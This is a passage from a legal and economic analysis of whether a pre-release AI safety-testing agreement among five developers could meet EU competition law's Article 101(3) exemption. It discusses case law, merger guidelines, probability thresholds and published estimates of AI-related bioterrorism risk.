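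The Commission uses two products to illustrate the overlap between the people who buy a product and the people who benefit. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so it counts as a benefit to them. People who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields, so the cleaner soil and water there generally do not count unless the customers are willing to pay for them. The developers' case is closer to the fuel example. A pandemic would also affect the Europeans who use their models, so the overlap is almost complete. It is much harder to show that these customers' share of a slightly lower risk makes up for three months' delay.

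Market coverage is a bigger problem. The Commission notes that if only two of ten washing-machine makers give up their more polluting models, customers can switch to the other eight and pollution may hardly fall. An agreement among five AI developers with most of the EU's sales would seem stronger. But each polluting machine that leaves the market reduces pollution a little, whereas an attacker needs only one model that will help. If a sixth developer has a capable model with weak safeguards, the five may have reduced the risk far less than their market share suggests.

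The Commission says that reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations may be of particular value. Reports from a government testing body that had examined the models before and after the agreement would therefore be stronger evidence than reports from the developers' own safety teams. Where there are no data for a quantitative analysis, the Commission may consider other evidence, as long as it shows a "clearly identifiable positive impact" on customers that is more than marginal. The Commission says it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and intends to give more guidance once it has dealt with enough cases.

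This is probably the most useful passage in either set of guidelines for a firm with a safety agreement, because it allows for real benefits that cannot readily be calculated. It would not help a firm that could have collected data but did not.

### What the courts did with thin evidence

MasterCard had far more data than the five developers are likely to have, and it still lost. Its case concerned the same kind of fee as the British litigation, but on cross-border card payments. In December 2007 the Commission found that these fees restricted competition by inflating what shops paid to accept cards. MasterCard argued, much as Visa later did in Britain, that the fees led more people to carry cards and so benefited shops as well as cardholders. The General Court rejected its challenge in May 2012 (case T-111/08), and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2014 (C-382/12 P).

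MasterCard supported the level of the fees with studies of what it cost the banks to process payments, guarantee them and give cardholders an interest-free period. Those costs do not measure what the system was worth to shops, and the studies left out other income that the banks earned from cards. The General Court held that growth in the card system was not enough without proof of a sufficiently close link between the fees and objective advantages for shops. It added that more cards in circulation could hurt shops by making it harder for them to resist the fees.

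The Court of Justice accepted that gains on a connected market can count. But if the people who gain are not substantially the same as the people who lose, those gains cannot make up for the harm by themselves. Benefits to cardholders could not justify a fee that brought shops no appreciable advantage of their own.

Developers could easily repeat MasterCard's mistake. Their files will hold many figures on hours of testing, prompts tried and staff employed, but these measure effort. The authority will want to know what that effort achieved for the people who had to wait. MasterCard eventually adopted a measure of that kind in 2009, when it agreed with the Commission to base its cross-border fees on the costs a shop avoids when a customer pays by card instead of cash.

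The *European Superleague* judgment of December 2023 (C-333/21) dealt with benefits that are harder to count. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European governing bodies of football, required clubs to get their approval before playing in a new competition. They said the rules helped protect sporting merit and share money with the lower levels of the game. The Court of Justice saw value in those aims but held that the approval rules restricted competition by object, because no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria limited the two bodies' discretion.

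FIFA and UEFA could still seek an exemption, but the Court required "convincing arguments and evidence", the formula from GSK's case. They had to show that the gains existed, how large they were, and that they made up for the harm to competition. The Court left the Madrid court that had referred the case to decide whether they had done so, considering the effects on different groups such as clubs, players and spectators. The Madrid court ruled against both bodies in May 2024.

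The Court's reference to the extent of the gains could cause trouble for AI developers. It does not necessarily require a number, but it fits poorly with the Commission's willingness, six months earlier, to consider benefits that firms cannot quantify. A developer that only described its safety benefit could satisfy the guidelines and still fail in court. The judgment also shows that a respectable aim proves little, because firms must show that their particular restriction helps, even if few people would deny that grassroots football deserves money or that preventing a pandemic is worth some delay.

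### How rarely the exemption succeeds

Bailey's *Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003* (2016) reviews how the exemption had worked since firms began assessing their own agreements in 2004. The Commission, national authorities and national courts had all considered the exemption, but in virtually all cases they held that it did not apply. The Commission had not yet adopted any decision under Regulation 1/2003 declaring that an agreement met the four conditions, and it does not appear to have adopted one in the ten years since.

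This record of contested cases makes a well-prepared firm's chances look worse than they are. Authorities tend to pursue agreements that look harmful, and if a firm supplies good evidence early, they can close the file without publishing anything. National authorities cannot formally decide that an agreement meets the conditions. The Commission has also exempted whole categories of agreement by regulation, which takes many of the easier cases out of dispute.

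A developer's lawyers can study many failed cases but almost no successful ones, so they have to guess how much evidence is enough. Bailey argues that the Commission should choose suitable cases and publish well-reasoned positive decisions, because firms may be less sceptical about the evidence requirements once they have seen another firm meet them. An AI safety agreement would be a striking candidate for such a decision, but a cautious Commission would probably prefer to start with a benefit it can measure.

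### Mergers and the argument over the old bar

Merging companies face almost the same test, and few of their efficiency claims have passed it. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors, efficiencies count only if they benefit consumers, result from the merger itself and are verifiable. To find them verifiable, the Commission must be "reasonably certain" that they will materialise, and it gives them less weight the further off they are.

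The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) wants a lower standard of proof. Its members are several dozen chief executives and chairs of large European multinationals, the kind of companies that make big acquisitions, so they stand to gain if merging firms have less to prove. In a paper for the review of the guidelines, ERT (2026) argued that "reasonably certain" demands more than EU law does. The Merger Regulation refers only to "substantiated and likely" efficiencies. To show harm, the Commission need only meet the *CK Telecoms* standard, and it may rely on models and probabilities. ERT concludes that the Commission cannot demand greater certainty from companies that predict a benefit.

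ERT also points out that no merger has ever been approved solely or mainly because its efficiencies outweighed the harm. It cites a study of EU merger decisions from 2012 to 2023, in which efficiency claims failed most often because the Commission could not sufficiently verify them, particularly when they concerned innovation or long-term benefits.

The legal argument is good but incomplete. In *CK Telecoms* the Court said that the same standard applies to prohibiting a merger and to clearing one. ERT extends this to a comparison between harms and benefits, a reasonable step that the Court did not take. The low success rate is also ambiguous, because either a strict authority or many weak claims would produce the same figures.

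AI developers could not simply borrow the argument, either. As ERT itself says, Article 101(3) is an exception to a Treaty prohibition, so courts must read it narrowly, whereas merger control contains no such prohibition. But the developers may not need the argument, because GSK's case already set the test they must meet at "sufficiently likely".

On 30 April 2026 the Commission published draft merger guidelines that moved much of the way towards ERT's position. Companies would have to explain how a merger produces its gains and how these reach consumers, in a "theory of benefit" that is the counterpart to the authority's theory of harm. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* describes it as a significant departure that the "more likely than not" standard would now apply to both theories. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, welcomed the change,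 saying that the draft requires "an equivalent degree of likelihood over time" for benefits and harms. It urged the Commission to be equally strict with its own long-range predictions of harm.

The consultancy Copenhagen Economics sees less change. Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* confirms that the three old conditions remain. Companies must still provide robust evidence specific to their case, show a clear causal link and quantify the gains where possible. The two readings are compatible, since the Commission may accept less certain gains than before and still require as many documents. Copenhagen Economics thinks the evidence required for innovation gains should stay demanding, because research finds that these gains are uncertain and depend on circumstances.

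In its June response to the consultation, the big-business group ERT (2026) complained that the draft left the Commission too much discretion and asked for more limiting principles and safe harbours. Comments closed on 26 June, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* (2026). In September the EU's top competition official said that the final text would be clearer (Law360, *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*), so it may differ from the draft in places. By early December adoption seemed to be days away. *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, quotes Tommaso Valletti, formerly the Commission's chief competition economist, who expects "carnage" as consultancies flood officials with claims of benefits.

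The Commission's draft merger guidelines contain its most recent thinking on benefits that are hard to verify, though they will not govern a safety agreement between companies that stay independent. Developers could write their own theory of benefit, setting out each step from the tests to a smaller chance of an attack, with the evidence for each step and the points at which it might fail. Where gains cannot be quantified exactly, Copenhagen Economics reports from a footnote in the draft that companies must still establish the magnitude of those gains and show that it exceeds the magnitude of the harm.

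## Whether a small cut in a small probability can be "sufficiently likely"

When the Court of Justice used the words "sufficiently likely" in GSK's case, the promised advantage was new medicines. Medicines are either developed or they aren't, so it makes sense to ask how likely they are. The five developers' promised advantage is a lower probability of a mass-casualty attack. They would almost certainly be wrong to say that their tests will prevent an attack this year, because there would probably have been none to prevent, but they may well be right that the tests make one less likely. An authority has to decide which of these claims must be "sufficiently likely" before it can apply the Court's standard, and no EU court appears to have decided this under Article 101(3).

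Lawyers could describe the benefit in three ways:

- The benefit is the averted disaster. The authority asks whether the agreement will probably stop an attack that would otherwise have happened.
- The benefit is the lower risk itself. People enjoy it from the day the risk falls, even if no attack was ever coming.
- The benefit is an expected value: the size of the possible gain multiplied by its probability. The probability does not have to reach any minimum.

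### Two invented agreements

Suppose that without any agreement, the yearly risk of a disaster that would kill one million people in the EU is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. (These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to obtain.) Under Agreement A, the five developers run common tests before each release. This agreement has a 60% chance of cutting the yearly risk by 4 in 10,000, a 30% chance of changing nothing, and a 10% chance of raising the risk by 4 in 10,000, perhaps because it keeps defensive tools off the market. Under Agreement B, the developers hold back every new model until engineers have removed its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, using a technique that may not work. This agreement has a 40% chance of cutting the yearly risk by 8 in 10,000 and a 60% chance of changing nothing.

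| | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lowering the risk | 60% | 40% |
| Expected cut in yearly risk | 2 in 10,000 | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths avoided per year | 200 | 320 |
| Benefit = averted disaster | fails | fails |
| Benefit = lower risk | passes | fails |
| Benefit = expected value | counts as 2 in 10,000 | counts as 3.2 in 10,000 |

The expected cut for A is 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 2, and for B it is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2.

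If the benefit is the averted disaster, neither agreement comes close to the 50% threshold. The chance that A prevents an attack in a given year is 60% of 4 in 10,000, or 0.024%. Even an agreement that removed the whole risk would have to run for about 693 years before it had probably prevented an attack. If it lasted ten years, it would pass only if the yearly risk without it were above 6.7%. On this description of the benefit, Article 101(3) could not cover protection against a rare disaster, however good or cheap the protection was, which would be strange for a rule about progress.

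Judges have not had to face this problem because, with ordinary dangers, lowering the risk also lowers the number of harms that occur. Suppose a million homes each have a yearly fire risk of 10 in 10,000, and the makers of electric heaters agree on a safer plug that cuts it to 6. The number of fires falls from about 1,000 a year to about 600, and the fire brigade can count the difference. There is no such average to count for a pandemic that would strike the whole EU at once.

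If the benefit is the lower risk, A passes because it is more likely than not to reduce the risk, and B fails because it has only a 40% chance of doing so. Yet B is better for the public on the developers' own figures. A European who doesn't know whether B works faces a yearly risk of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 in 10,000. Under A, the same person faces 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 8 in 10,000.

The developers behind B could argue that their benefit is certain. If "the risk" means the best estimate on today's evidence, B lowers it from 10 to 6.8 in 10,000 on the day it takes effect. The lower risk is then the same thing as the expected value, and the 50% threshold makes no difference. The threshold excludes B only if "the risk" means a fact that specialists are trying to find out, much as engineers try to find out whether a bridge has a crack. A court would probably adopt this second meaning.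 The Court of Justice requires an objective advantage, and an estimate can fall merely because somebody changed their mind.

Whether an agreement meets the threshold also depends on how the developers package it. Suppose the developers of B add a small, unrelated safeguard with a 30% chance of cutting the risk by 2 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the two measures works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%, so the package will probably lower the risk by 2 in 10,000 or more, even though B itself is no better. An authority could answer that a cut of 2 in 10,000 is too small to be an "appreciable" advantage, as the Court requires, but it would then need some idea of what counts as appreciable.

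This is a problem even for A. If A works, it removes 40% of the risk and avoids 400 expected deaths a year, which sounds appreciable. Across some 450 million people, though, that lowers each person's yearly risk of death by slightly less than one in a million, while road accidents in the EU kill about 45 people per million every year. Both descriptions are accurate, and each side would use the one that helps its case.

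Paragraphs 92 to 94 of the GSK judgment, which Chillin'Competition reprinted, give some support both to treating the advantage as the averted disaster and to treating it as the lower risk. In paragraph 93 the Court referred to the "occurrence" of the advantage, which suggests an event, perhaps the averted disaster. In paragraph 94 it approved asking whether it is more likely than not that the agreement "must make it possible to obtain appreciable advantages". A developer would stress "make it possible", since a lower risk does that. The Court also said that the Commission's approach "may" entail this comparison, which leaves a little room for another one. Paragraph 92 requires the advantages to compensate for the harm to competition, so their size matters as well as their likelihood. But the Court was considering asthma medicines, and it would be unwise to rest an exemption on its exact wording.

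### A pacemaker that might fail

Outside competition law, the Court of Justice has already treated a risk as a present fact. In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13), German health insurers sued the maker of pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The maker had found that some of its products might fail and had advised surgeons to consider replacing the pacemakers. The insurers wanted the maker to pay for the operations. Nobody examined the pacemakers in dispute after their removal, so nobody knew whether they were faulty. According to the legal blog EU Law Radar, expert evidence put the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level.

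The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for damage caused by defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In March 2015, in a case about pacemakers and defibrillators, the Court held that if devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the particular device was. It stressed the patients' vulnerability and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". The pacemakers' maker had to pay for the replacement surgery. *Strict product liability for recall of medicinal devices* (2015), a blog post on consumer law, explains that the defibrillators' maker had advised doctors simply to deactivate a switch, so the Court left the German judges to decide whether that was enough.

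The patients had therefore suffered a loss even if their pacemakers would have worked perfectly for the rest of their lives. The same logic supports treating a lower risk as a gain that people have now. It also fits AI models rather well in one respect. Every copy of a model is the same, so if testers find a way around one copy's safeguards, it will work on the others.

*Don't skip a beat*, a post on the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells's blog, also concludes from the judgment that the greater the potential harm, the lower the threshold for liability. If that idea carried over to Article 101(3), averting a pandemic would require less certainty than cutting prices, and B might be exempt at 40%.

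That reasoning probably doesn't carry over to Article 101(3). The directive concerns compensation, and the judges did not have to weigh the safer device against any loss of competition. The insurers could also rely on a failure rate that engineers had measured across many devices, whereas nobody has measured a comparable rate for pandemics. Testers might well establish that a model's safeguards are weak, but the likelihood that this would lead to a disaster would still be a matter of judgement. Finally, the Court made proof easier for people exposed to a danger, at the expense of the firm that had created it. The five developers would be asking for the same leniency, although they make the product and would be restricting competition.

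Critics also fault the judgment as a ruling on product liability. Sanchez-Graells worries that producers will pass the extra cost on to patients and price some of them out. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, wrote that the Court had painted with a broad brush and that its test "may itself be defective". Bergkamp also pointed out that the Court's reasoning covers everything necessary to restore the expected level of safety, while its formal answer to the German court covers only surgery necessary to overcome the defect. A developer should expect an authority to rely on the narrower answer.

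### Proof without scientific consensus

*Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15) raises a different question, what a court should do when science cannot settle the matter. A Frenchman received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His symptoms appeared in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer, and he died in 2011. No medical research established a link, so they relied on the short time between the injections and the illness and on the lack of any personal or family history of the disease.

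The family won in the first court and lost on appeal. France's highest civil court set the appeal ruling aside, but a second appeal court, in Paris, also ruled against the family. The Paris judges noted that health authorities had rejected a link, that nobody knew what causes multiple sclerosis, and that 92% to 95% of patients have no family history of it. The last point is a good one, because if nearly all patients lack a family history, its absence is almost no evidence that the vaccine caused the disease.

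The case then went to the Court of Justice, where an Advocate General gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. Bobek (2017) argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* that a claimant need not produce medical research. Requiring it could make liability practically impossible to establish where research is lacking, however good the other evidence. A judge deciding what caused one person's illness also has a different task from a scientist asking whether a vaccine can cause that illness in general.

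The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed. According to its press release, *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017), national judges may rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence if it lets them reach their conclusion with "a sufficiently high degree of probability". The defect must appear to be the most plausible explanation of the damage. The victim still bears the burden of proof, and no court or legislature may treat a fixed list of indications as automatic proof.

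The refusal to demand conclusive scientific proof where it is unavailable helps the developers. An authority that rejected their claim merely because no study had measured the effect of safeguards on pandemics would be making the mistake that the Court condemned. Test records, incident reports and the opinions of biosecurity specialists could together be serious, specific and consistent evidence that the risk has fallen.

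The French family had an illness to explain, but the "most plausible explanation" test works against anyone who describes the benefit as an averted disaster. If the yearly risk of an attack without any agreement was 0.1%, there was a 99.9% chance of a quiet year anyway. After a year of testing without an attack, the most plausible explanation is therefore that no attack was coming.

Unlike the family, the developers are also producers, which matters for fairness. Bobek noted that countries may adapt their rules of evidence because consumers know less than producers, especially in the drug industry. In a dispute over common tests, the producers are the ones asking for help. A new directive, which also covers software, goes further in the consumer's favour for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts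 are to presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. If a model ever helped a terrorist, this presumption would be more likely to hurt the developers than to help them.

*C-621/15*, a commentary for the *Medical Law Review*, criticises the judgment even for vaccines. It argues that the Court distorted scientific knowledge and was improperly indifferent to how scientists produce it, and warns that this may encourage vaccine scepticism. A competition authority could make a similar complaint about a safety claim that rested on suggestive facts without a sound method.

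### Antibiotics in animal feed

The EU courts came closest to weighing a small, uncertain risk in two judgments of 11 September 2002, *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99) and *Alpharma* (T-70/99). In 1998 the Council had withdrawn permission to add certain antibiotics to animal feed. Farmers used them to make animals grow faster, and the Council feared that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Two manufacturers challenged the ban, Pfizer for virginiamycin and Alpharma for bacitracin zinc. They argued that the science did not support it, and both lost.

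In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance relied on the precautionary principle, which allows public institutions to act against a risk before science has fully established it. The court described risk as a function of probability. A risk assessment has to estimate both how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. The institutions then decide what level of risk society should not accept, and may consider how severe, lasting or irreversible the harm would be. This approach has no 50% threshold, and a small chance of a terrible harm can be enough to justify action, so the precautionary principle is the closest thing in EU law to the expected-value description.

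The judges did set a lower limit on the evidence. The institutions may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on conjecture that has not been scientifically verified. *Precautionary principle*, an article on the two judgments, notes that the institutions also cannot be required to have conclusive evidence that the risk is real. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as possible, from experts who are excellent, independent and open about their work.

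A developer might therefore propose the same approach under Article 101(3). The authority would first check that the danger and the remedy have adequate scientific support, and then weigh probability and severity together. B would have a fair chance under this approach. The developer could add that protecting health forms part of the EU's other policies, as the judges said in *Alpharma*, and that competition is one of those policies.

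However, the precautionary principle gives power to public institutions. The Council is politically accountable for the level of risk it accepts, and the courts limited their review to manifest errors because the Treaty gives that responsibility to the institutions. Article 101(3) gives private firms no comparable discretion, and they have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

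Precaution can also count against the agreement. A has a 10% chance of making things worse, and an authority as cautious as the Council was about antibiotics might give that risk heavy weight.

The AI Act gives some support for treating an AI-assisted pandemic as more than hypothetical, since the EU legislature thought the dangers of the most capable models real enough to impose duties on their developers. But *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty, not as a rigorous or quantifiable category. Past crises have documented the systemic risks of banking, whereas Carey describes those of AI models as "speculative, diffuse" and bound up with the society that uses them. Carey also objects that the Act lets companies decide much of what counts as systemic risk. The risk assessments that the five developers file under the Act would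 therefore largely reflect their own judgments and provide little independent support.

### Could huge stakes justify any cartel?

Expected value appeals to people who worry about catastrophe, but relying on it is dangerous in competition enforcement. Suppose the five developers agreed to double their prices, arguing that expensive AI spreads more slowly, which gives society time to adapt, and that each year this has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the whole population of the EU. That is 4,500 expected lives a year, far more than A or B would save. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the figure would be 45, but no authority could prove that. With stakes that large, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check and that the cartel's own members supplied.

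Anyone could also make this argument. A sixth developer, shut out of the scheme, could claim a 1 in 100,000 chance that faster AI would discover a vaccine that saves the same 450 million people. The authority would then have two very large estimates, one for the agreement and one against it, and no way to choose between them. Firms in other industries would soon cite catastrophes too. Cement makers, for example, might defend price fixing as a way to pay for stronger flood defences.

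Defenders of expected value have two answers. The first is that Article 101(3) has other conditions. A price increase is not indispensable for giving society time if limited testing would do as well, and five dominant developers who stopped competing on price would be close to eliminating competition. Huge stakes therefore could not justify *any* cartel, but they would make the first two conditions almost worthless, leaving only the other two as real limits. The second answer is to borrow the lower limit from the antibiotics judgments and give no weight to a figure without scientific support. The price cartel's 1 in 100,000 would then count for nothing, while B's 40% would count if specialists could explain and defend it.

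An authority would find that rule hard to apply, because most real claims would be neither baseless nor well supported. The Council could decide which claims had enough support with the help of independent scientists, but under Regulation 1/2003 the firms that stand to gain would decide first.

People who prefer the 50% threshold can also point out that B probably does nothing, while every customer certainly waits. An authority would find it odd to write that an agreement probably has no benefit and then exempt it. But when the stakes are high enough, people often accept a certain harm for a less-than-even chance of a benefit. A patient with a fatal illness will usually take a drug that has a 40% chance of curing it, even if the side effects are certain.

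### The cost of each mistake

An authority can err by exempting an agreement that turns out to be useless or by blocking one that would have worked. The European Union's note to the OECD mentions both kinds of error in the context of mergers, where the Court of Justice treated the allocation of the burden of proof as one way to avoid them. In its remarks on agreements and abuses of dominance, however, the note focuses mainly on the risk of failing to stop harmful conduct. It says this error is becoming more likely and more harmful to society, and that requiring authorities to provide more proof of an infringement could make the problem worse. Officials who think this way are unlikely to relax the standard for an exemption.

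A little algebra shows what the threshold ought to depend on. Let *C* be the cost of the restriction to customers and *G* the gain if the agreement works, in the same units, and let *p* be the probability that it works. Exempting a useless agreement loses *C*. Blocking a useful one loses *G* − *C*. Exemption is the better choice when

*p* × (*G* − *C*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which simplifies to *p* > *C*/*G*. "More likely than not" is therefore the right threshold only when a working agreement gains exactly twice what it costs. If it gains ten times its cost, a 10% chance is enough, and if it gains only a quarter more than its cost, the authority should want 80%.

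Now suppose that customers dislike the delay as much as they would value a cut of 2.5 in 10,000 in the yearly risk. (Whether anyone could establish such a figure is a separate and difficult question.) For B, *C*/*G* is 2.5/8, or about 31%, so its 40% chance is high enough. A's expected cut is only 2 in 10,000, which is too small to make up for the delay. The 50% threshold gives the wrong result for both, because B fails it and A passes. A may also get more credit than it deserves. Under paragraph 93 of the GSK judgment, an authority that finds the advantage sufficiently likely may "presume" that the agreement brings it. Read literally, this credits A with the full 4 in 10,000, which is more than enough to make up for the delay. An authority could avoid the error with A by discounting the benefit when it weighs it against the harm, and nothing in the judgment seems to forbid that.

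The best defence of the threshold is that the algebra assumes someone knows *p* and *G*. In practice the firms would supply both, and they have good reason to choose generous figures. Judges are reasonably good at deciding which of two accounts is more believable but poor at telling 31% from 40%, so a crude rule may produce fewer mistakes than a refined one they can't apply. If B is blocked and the danger is serious, the EU can still order the precaution by law. The judges in *Alpharma* accepted that institutions may act at very short notice without a full risk assessment when health requires it.

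On the other side, a mistaken exemption is easier to undo than a mistaken refusal. If an exempt agreement proves useless, the authority can reopen the matter, and customers have lost some months of access to better models. Nobody can undo a pandemic that a refused agreement might have prevented. The judges in *Alpharma* allowed the institutions to consider whether harm is reversible. Legislation is also a weak safeguard if legislators take years over it and developers release a new model every few months. Many good agreements would never reach an authority, because firms that risk a heavy fine will not try B if their lawyers tell them that 40% fails, and they may hesitate over A as well. No decision or statistic would record those losses.

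Some losses from a useless agreement would last too, which weakens the reversibility argument. Five rivals who have learnt to coordinate their releases may find it easy to coordinate other things, and a delayed model might have helped to develop a vaccine. But the developers can limit how long a mistake would last. In paragraph 93 the Court was discussing exemptions "for a specified period", as the old notification system provided. The developers could write such a period into the agreement, say two years, and end it earlier if independent testers find that the technique behind B doesn't work. This makes *C* smaller, which helps if the authority weighs expected values, and even if it doesn't, the authority has less reason to fear a mistake.

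Under current law, A has the better legal case, although B would protect more people. The developers would do well to show that their agreement will probably lower the risk appreciably, and to set out the expected value in case a court is willing to consider it. Either way, they need to defend the 60%, the 40% and the original 10 in 10,000, which an authority would probably attack first.

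## Estimating how far an agreement lowers a risk that has no track record

To defend their common tests, the five developers need to estimate the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack with and without the agreement. There have been no such attacks, and an authority can learn little about the risk from their absence.

### How little a quiet record proves

Let *p* be the yearly probability of the disaster, and suppose that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually put the upper bound on *p* at the value for which so quiet a record would have had only a 5% chance:

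(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the same rule of thumb that works for failed attempts to trick a model. With 95% confidence, a hundred years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 3%. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years. The rule is too crude for short records, where even the exact upper bound is almost useless, at 53% after four years without a catastrophe and 95% after one.

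The developers have to show a change in the risk, which is harder still. Suppose the risk without the agreement were known to be exactly 10 in 10,000 a year, and the agreement cut it to 6, as Agreement A would if it worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual 5% significance level, an observer would need roughly 33,000 years of records, enough to expect 33 disasters without the agreement and 20 with it. A single year without a disaster is only about 1.0004 times as likely if the agreement works as if it does nothing.

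The years before the agreement provide a little evidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written for the research organisation SaferAI, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose. Fifty years without an attack would give a bound of 6% a year, sixty times the 10 in 10,000 in the example. Nearly all of those years passed before anyone could ask a chatbot for help, so they provide little evidence about the risk now in dispute.

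Regulators do accept estimates that nobody could confirm by waiting. American rules require that failures which would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Since no manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures would occur. The developers would have to do something similar, but they can't test a terrorist's intentions the way an engineer can run a valve until it breaks.

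### Splitting the disaster into steps

An event tree starts from something that could lead to disaster, such as a person deciding to make a pathogen, and follows the possible outcomes forward. It branches on whether the person manages to grow the pathogen, whether the police intervene, and whether the outbreak spreads. Analysts give each branch a probability, multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in disaster, and add the results. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

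Murray and colleagues adapt these techniques to AI in six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios to represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick measurable signs of what a model can do, such as its scores on particular tests.
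5. Ask specialists how much a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

Finally, a computer picks a value for each factor from the range the specialists gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The five developers would have to run the whole exercise twice, with and without their agreement.

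Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a chain of this kind to produce a numerical estimate for a scenario in which a lone attacker, or a very small group, engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti starts with about 150,000 people who have a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. If 20% of the first group (30,000 people), 1% of the second (200,000) and 0.1% of the third (200,000) could make the virus in a laboratory, Righetti's central estimate, after allowing for those the authorities would catch or stop, is 89,000 people.

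Very few of them would want to. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million of the trained biologists would try in a given year, and far fewer of the rest. An attack then has a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which might kill 2.5 million people. The result is a 0.15% yearly chance of such an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. (Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750. Righetti's figure is the middle of the simulated results, which need not equal the product of the middle inputs.)

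Righetti then supposes that an AI model can help people do the laboratory work and plan the attack. The share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%, and more people try. The yearly risk rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave middle estimates of 0.1% without this help and 0.6% with it.

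Some of these inputs have much stronger evidence behind them than others. Anyone can look up how many people hold a degree, and researchers can test how many beginners succeed in a laboratory. The estimate of how many people would try relies on a few historical cases and a good deal of judgement. If the true number were ten times higher, the risks with and without AI help would both rise about tenfold, but their ratio would stay much the same. The developers could therefore defend a claim that they had halved the AI-related part of the risk more easily than a claim that they had lowered the risk by 40 in 10,000. But if the AI-related part is tiny, halving it may not justify a delay for every customer.

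Near misses can supply some of the missing data. American nuclear regulators have used them since 1979. When something goes wrong at a power station, they calculate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core. The risk for a given year is then the number of near misses that year multiplied by the average chance that one becomes a disaster.

The developers could try to estimate the reduction from confirmed cases of users getting dangerous biological help. To use invented numbers, if there were 12 cases before the agreement and 7 after it, and each had a 1 in 12,000 chance of ending in an epidemic, the risk would fall from 10 in 10,000 to about 6. But the 1 in 12,000 figure is another judgement, and safeguards probably stop the clumsiest users first. If the five missing cases came from people who would have failed anyway, the remaining seven account for all of the original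 risk and the agreement hasn't lowered it. Both counts also leave out anyone skilful enough to avoid detection.

### What specialists and forecasters expect

Where there are no data, risk analysts ask experts for estimates. In SaferAI's procedure, each specialist first independently writes down a best estimate and a range for each quantity. The specialists then see everyone's answers, discuss the differences and revise their figures in private. A facilitator combines the revised figures. The private rounds stop the most senior participant from dictating the result.

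The largest exercise on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", non-specialists who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. Participants also said how their answer would change if AI models acquired certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

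In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Forecasters without specialist knowledge gave similar answers.

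With precautions, the independent specialists' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, a cut of 85 in 10,000 that developers would want to quote in defence of their safeguards. But the estimate assumed that developers would keep the inner workings of frontier models private and protect them against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It also assumed that major economies would make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. Five AI developers can take some of the precautions for their models, but they can't impose the DNA checks.

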